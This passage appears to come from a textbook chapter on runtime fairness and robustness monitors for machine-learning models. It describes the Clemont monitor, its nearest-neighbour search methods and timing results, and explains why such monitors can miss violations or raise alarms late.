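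Once a model has been tested and put into use, a runtime monitor can check the decisions the model makes. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor called Clemont, which raises an alarm when two similar inputs have led to different outputs. It also lists the earlier cases that conflict with the new one, so that a person can review them.

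A monitor for a property of single runs can forget each decision after checking it. Clemont has to keep them all, because any of them could form a violating pair with the next. For each new input, it has to find every stored input within a distance ε, a task known as fixed-radius nearest-neighbour search. The simplest way is to compare the new input with every stored one, which takes a million comparisons after a million decisions. Clemont also offers three faster methods:

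- **A k-d tree** repeatedly divides the space of inputs in two, so a search can skip regions that are too far away. The search time grows roughly as n^{1−1/d} for n stored inputs with d attributes. For a million inputs, that is about 1,000 steps with two attributes but 560,000 with 24, so the advantage nearly disappears.
- **Sorting** gives each input a single number, chosen so that inputs whose numbers differ by more than ε must be more than ε apart. The monitor then compares the new input only with those whose numbers are close. This works for ordinary straight-line distance but not for the largest difference in any attribute.
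- **A binary decision diagram**, a compact way of storing a set of bit strings, records which cells of a grid of width ε contain earlier inputs. If the new input's cell and the adjacent cells are empty, it has no close neighbours. If an adjacent cell is occupied, the monitor checks the inputs there one by one. This works only for the largest difference in any attribute.

Rebuilding a tree or a sorted list after every decision would take too long. Clemont therefore keeps recent decisions in a short list, searches that list directly, and rebuilds the main index only when the list is full. It can also divide the attributes among several processors. If the largest difference between two inputs is at most ε, they differ by at most ε in every attribute, so each processor finds the inputs that are close in its share of the attributes, and the monitor keeps those that every processor found.

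The monitor took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision, even for image models with over 350 million parameters and inputs of 150,000 numbers. The model's size doesn't affect this time, because the monitor uses only inputs and outputs. On German Credit, Adult and COMPAS, it took less than 6 milliseconds per decision. Direct comparison was the fastest method on all of these benchmarks, which have at most tens of thousands of inputs. In a separate test with 10.5 million inputs, decision diagrams were fastest when there were few attributes and ε was large, but became the slowest as the number of attributes grew.

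Gupta and colleagues found that robust training reduced the number of alarms but usually didn't eliminate them.

### What a monitor misses

A monitor can find a violation only if the model receives both inputs in the pair. Suppose the monitor looks for pairs of applicants to the lending model who have different values of s, incomes within 0.001 of each other and different decisions. If the two groups are equally large and incomes are spread evenly, 1,000 applicants will include about 83 such pairs on average. But real applicants also differ in many other ways. If a pair must match on ten more attributes, and two random applicants have a one in ten chance of matching on each, even a million applicants will include only 0.008 such pairs on average. The monitor would almost certainly find no violation, although s affects the decision for one applicant in six.

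The choice of distance can also hide violations. For images, Gupta and colleagues used another network to measure how similar two pictures are in meaning. The monitor usually raised fewer alarms as they corrupted the pictures more heavily. They suspect that the corrupted pictures were more than ε from the originals, so the monitor no longer compared them.

A monitor that relies on past decisions also raises its alarm late, because the first person in the pair has already received a decision. For exact individual fairness, a lender can avoid both problems by also running the model on each new applicant with every other value of the protected attribute. With two values, this takes one extra run and no stored history. It catches every violation that involves a real applicant before the lender sends the decision. Clemont is more useful when an outside auditor sees the decisions but can't query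 the model, or when "similar" allows small changes in so many attributes that nobody could run every version.
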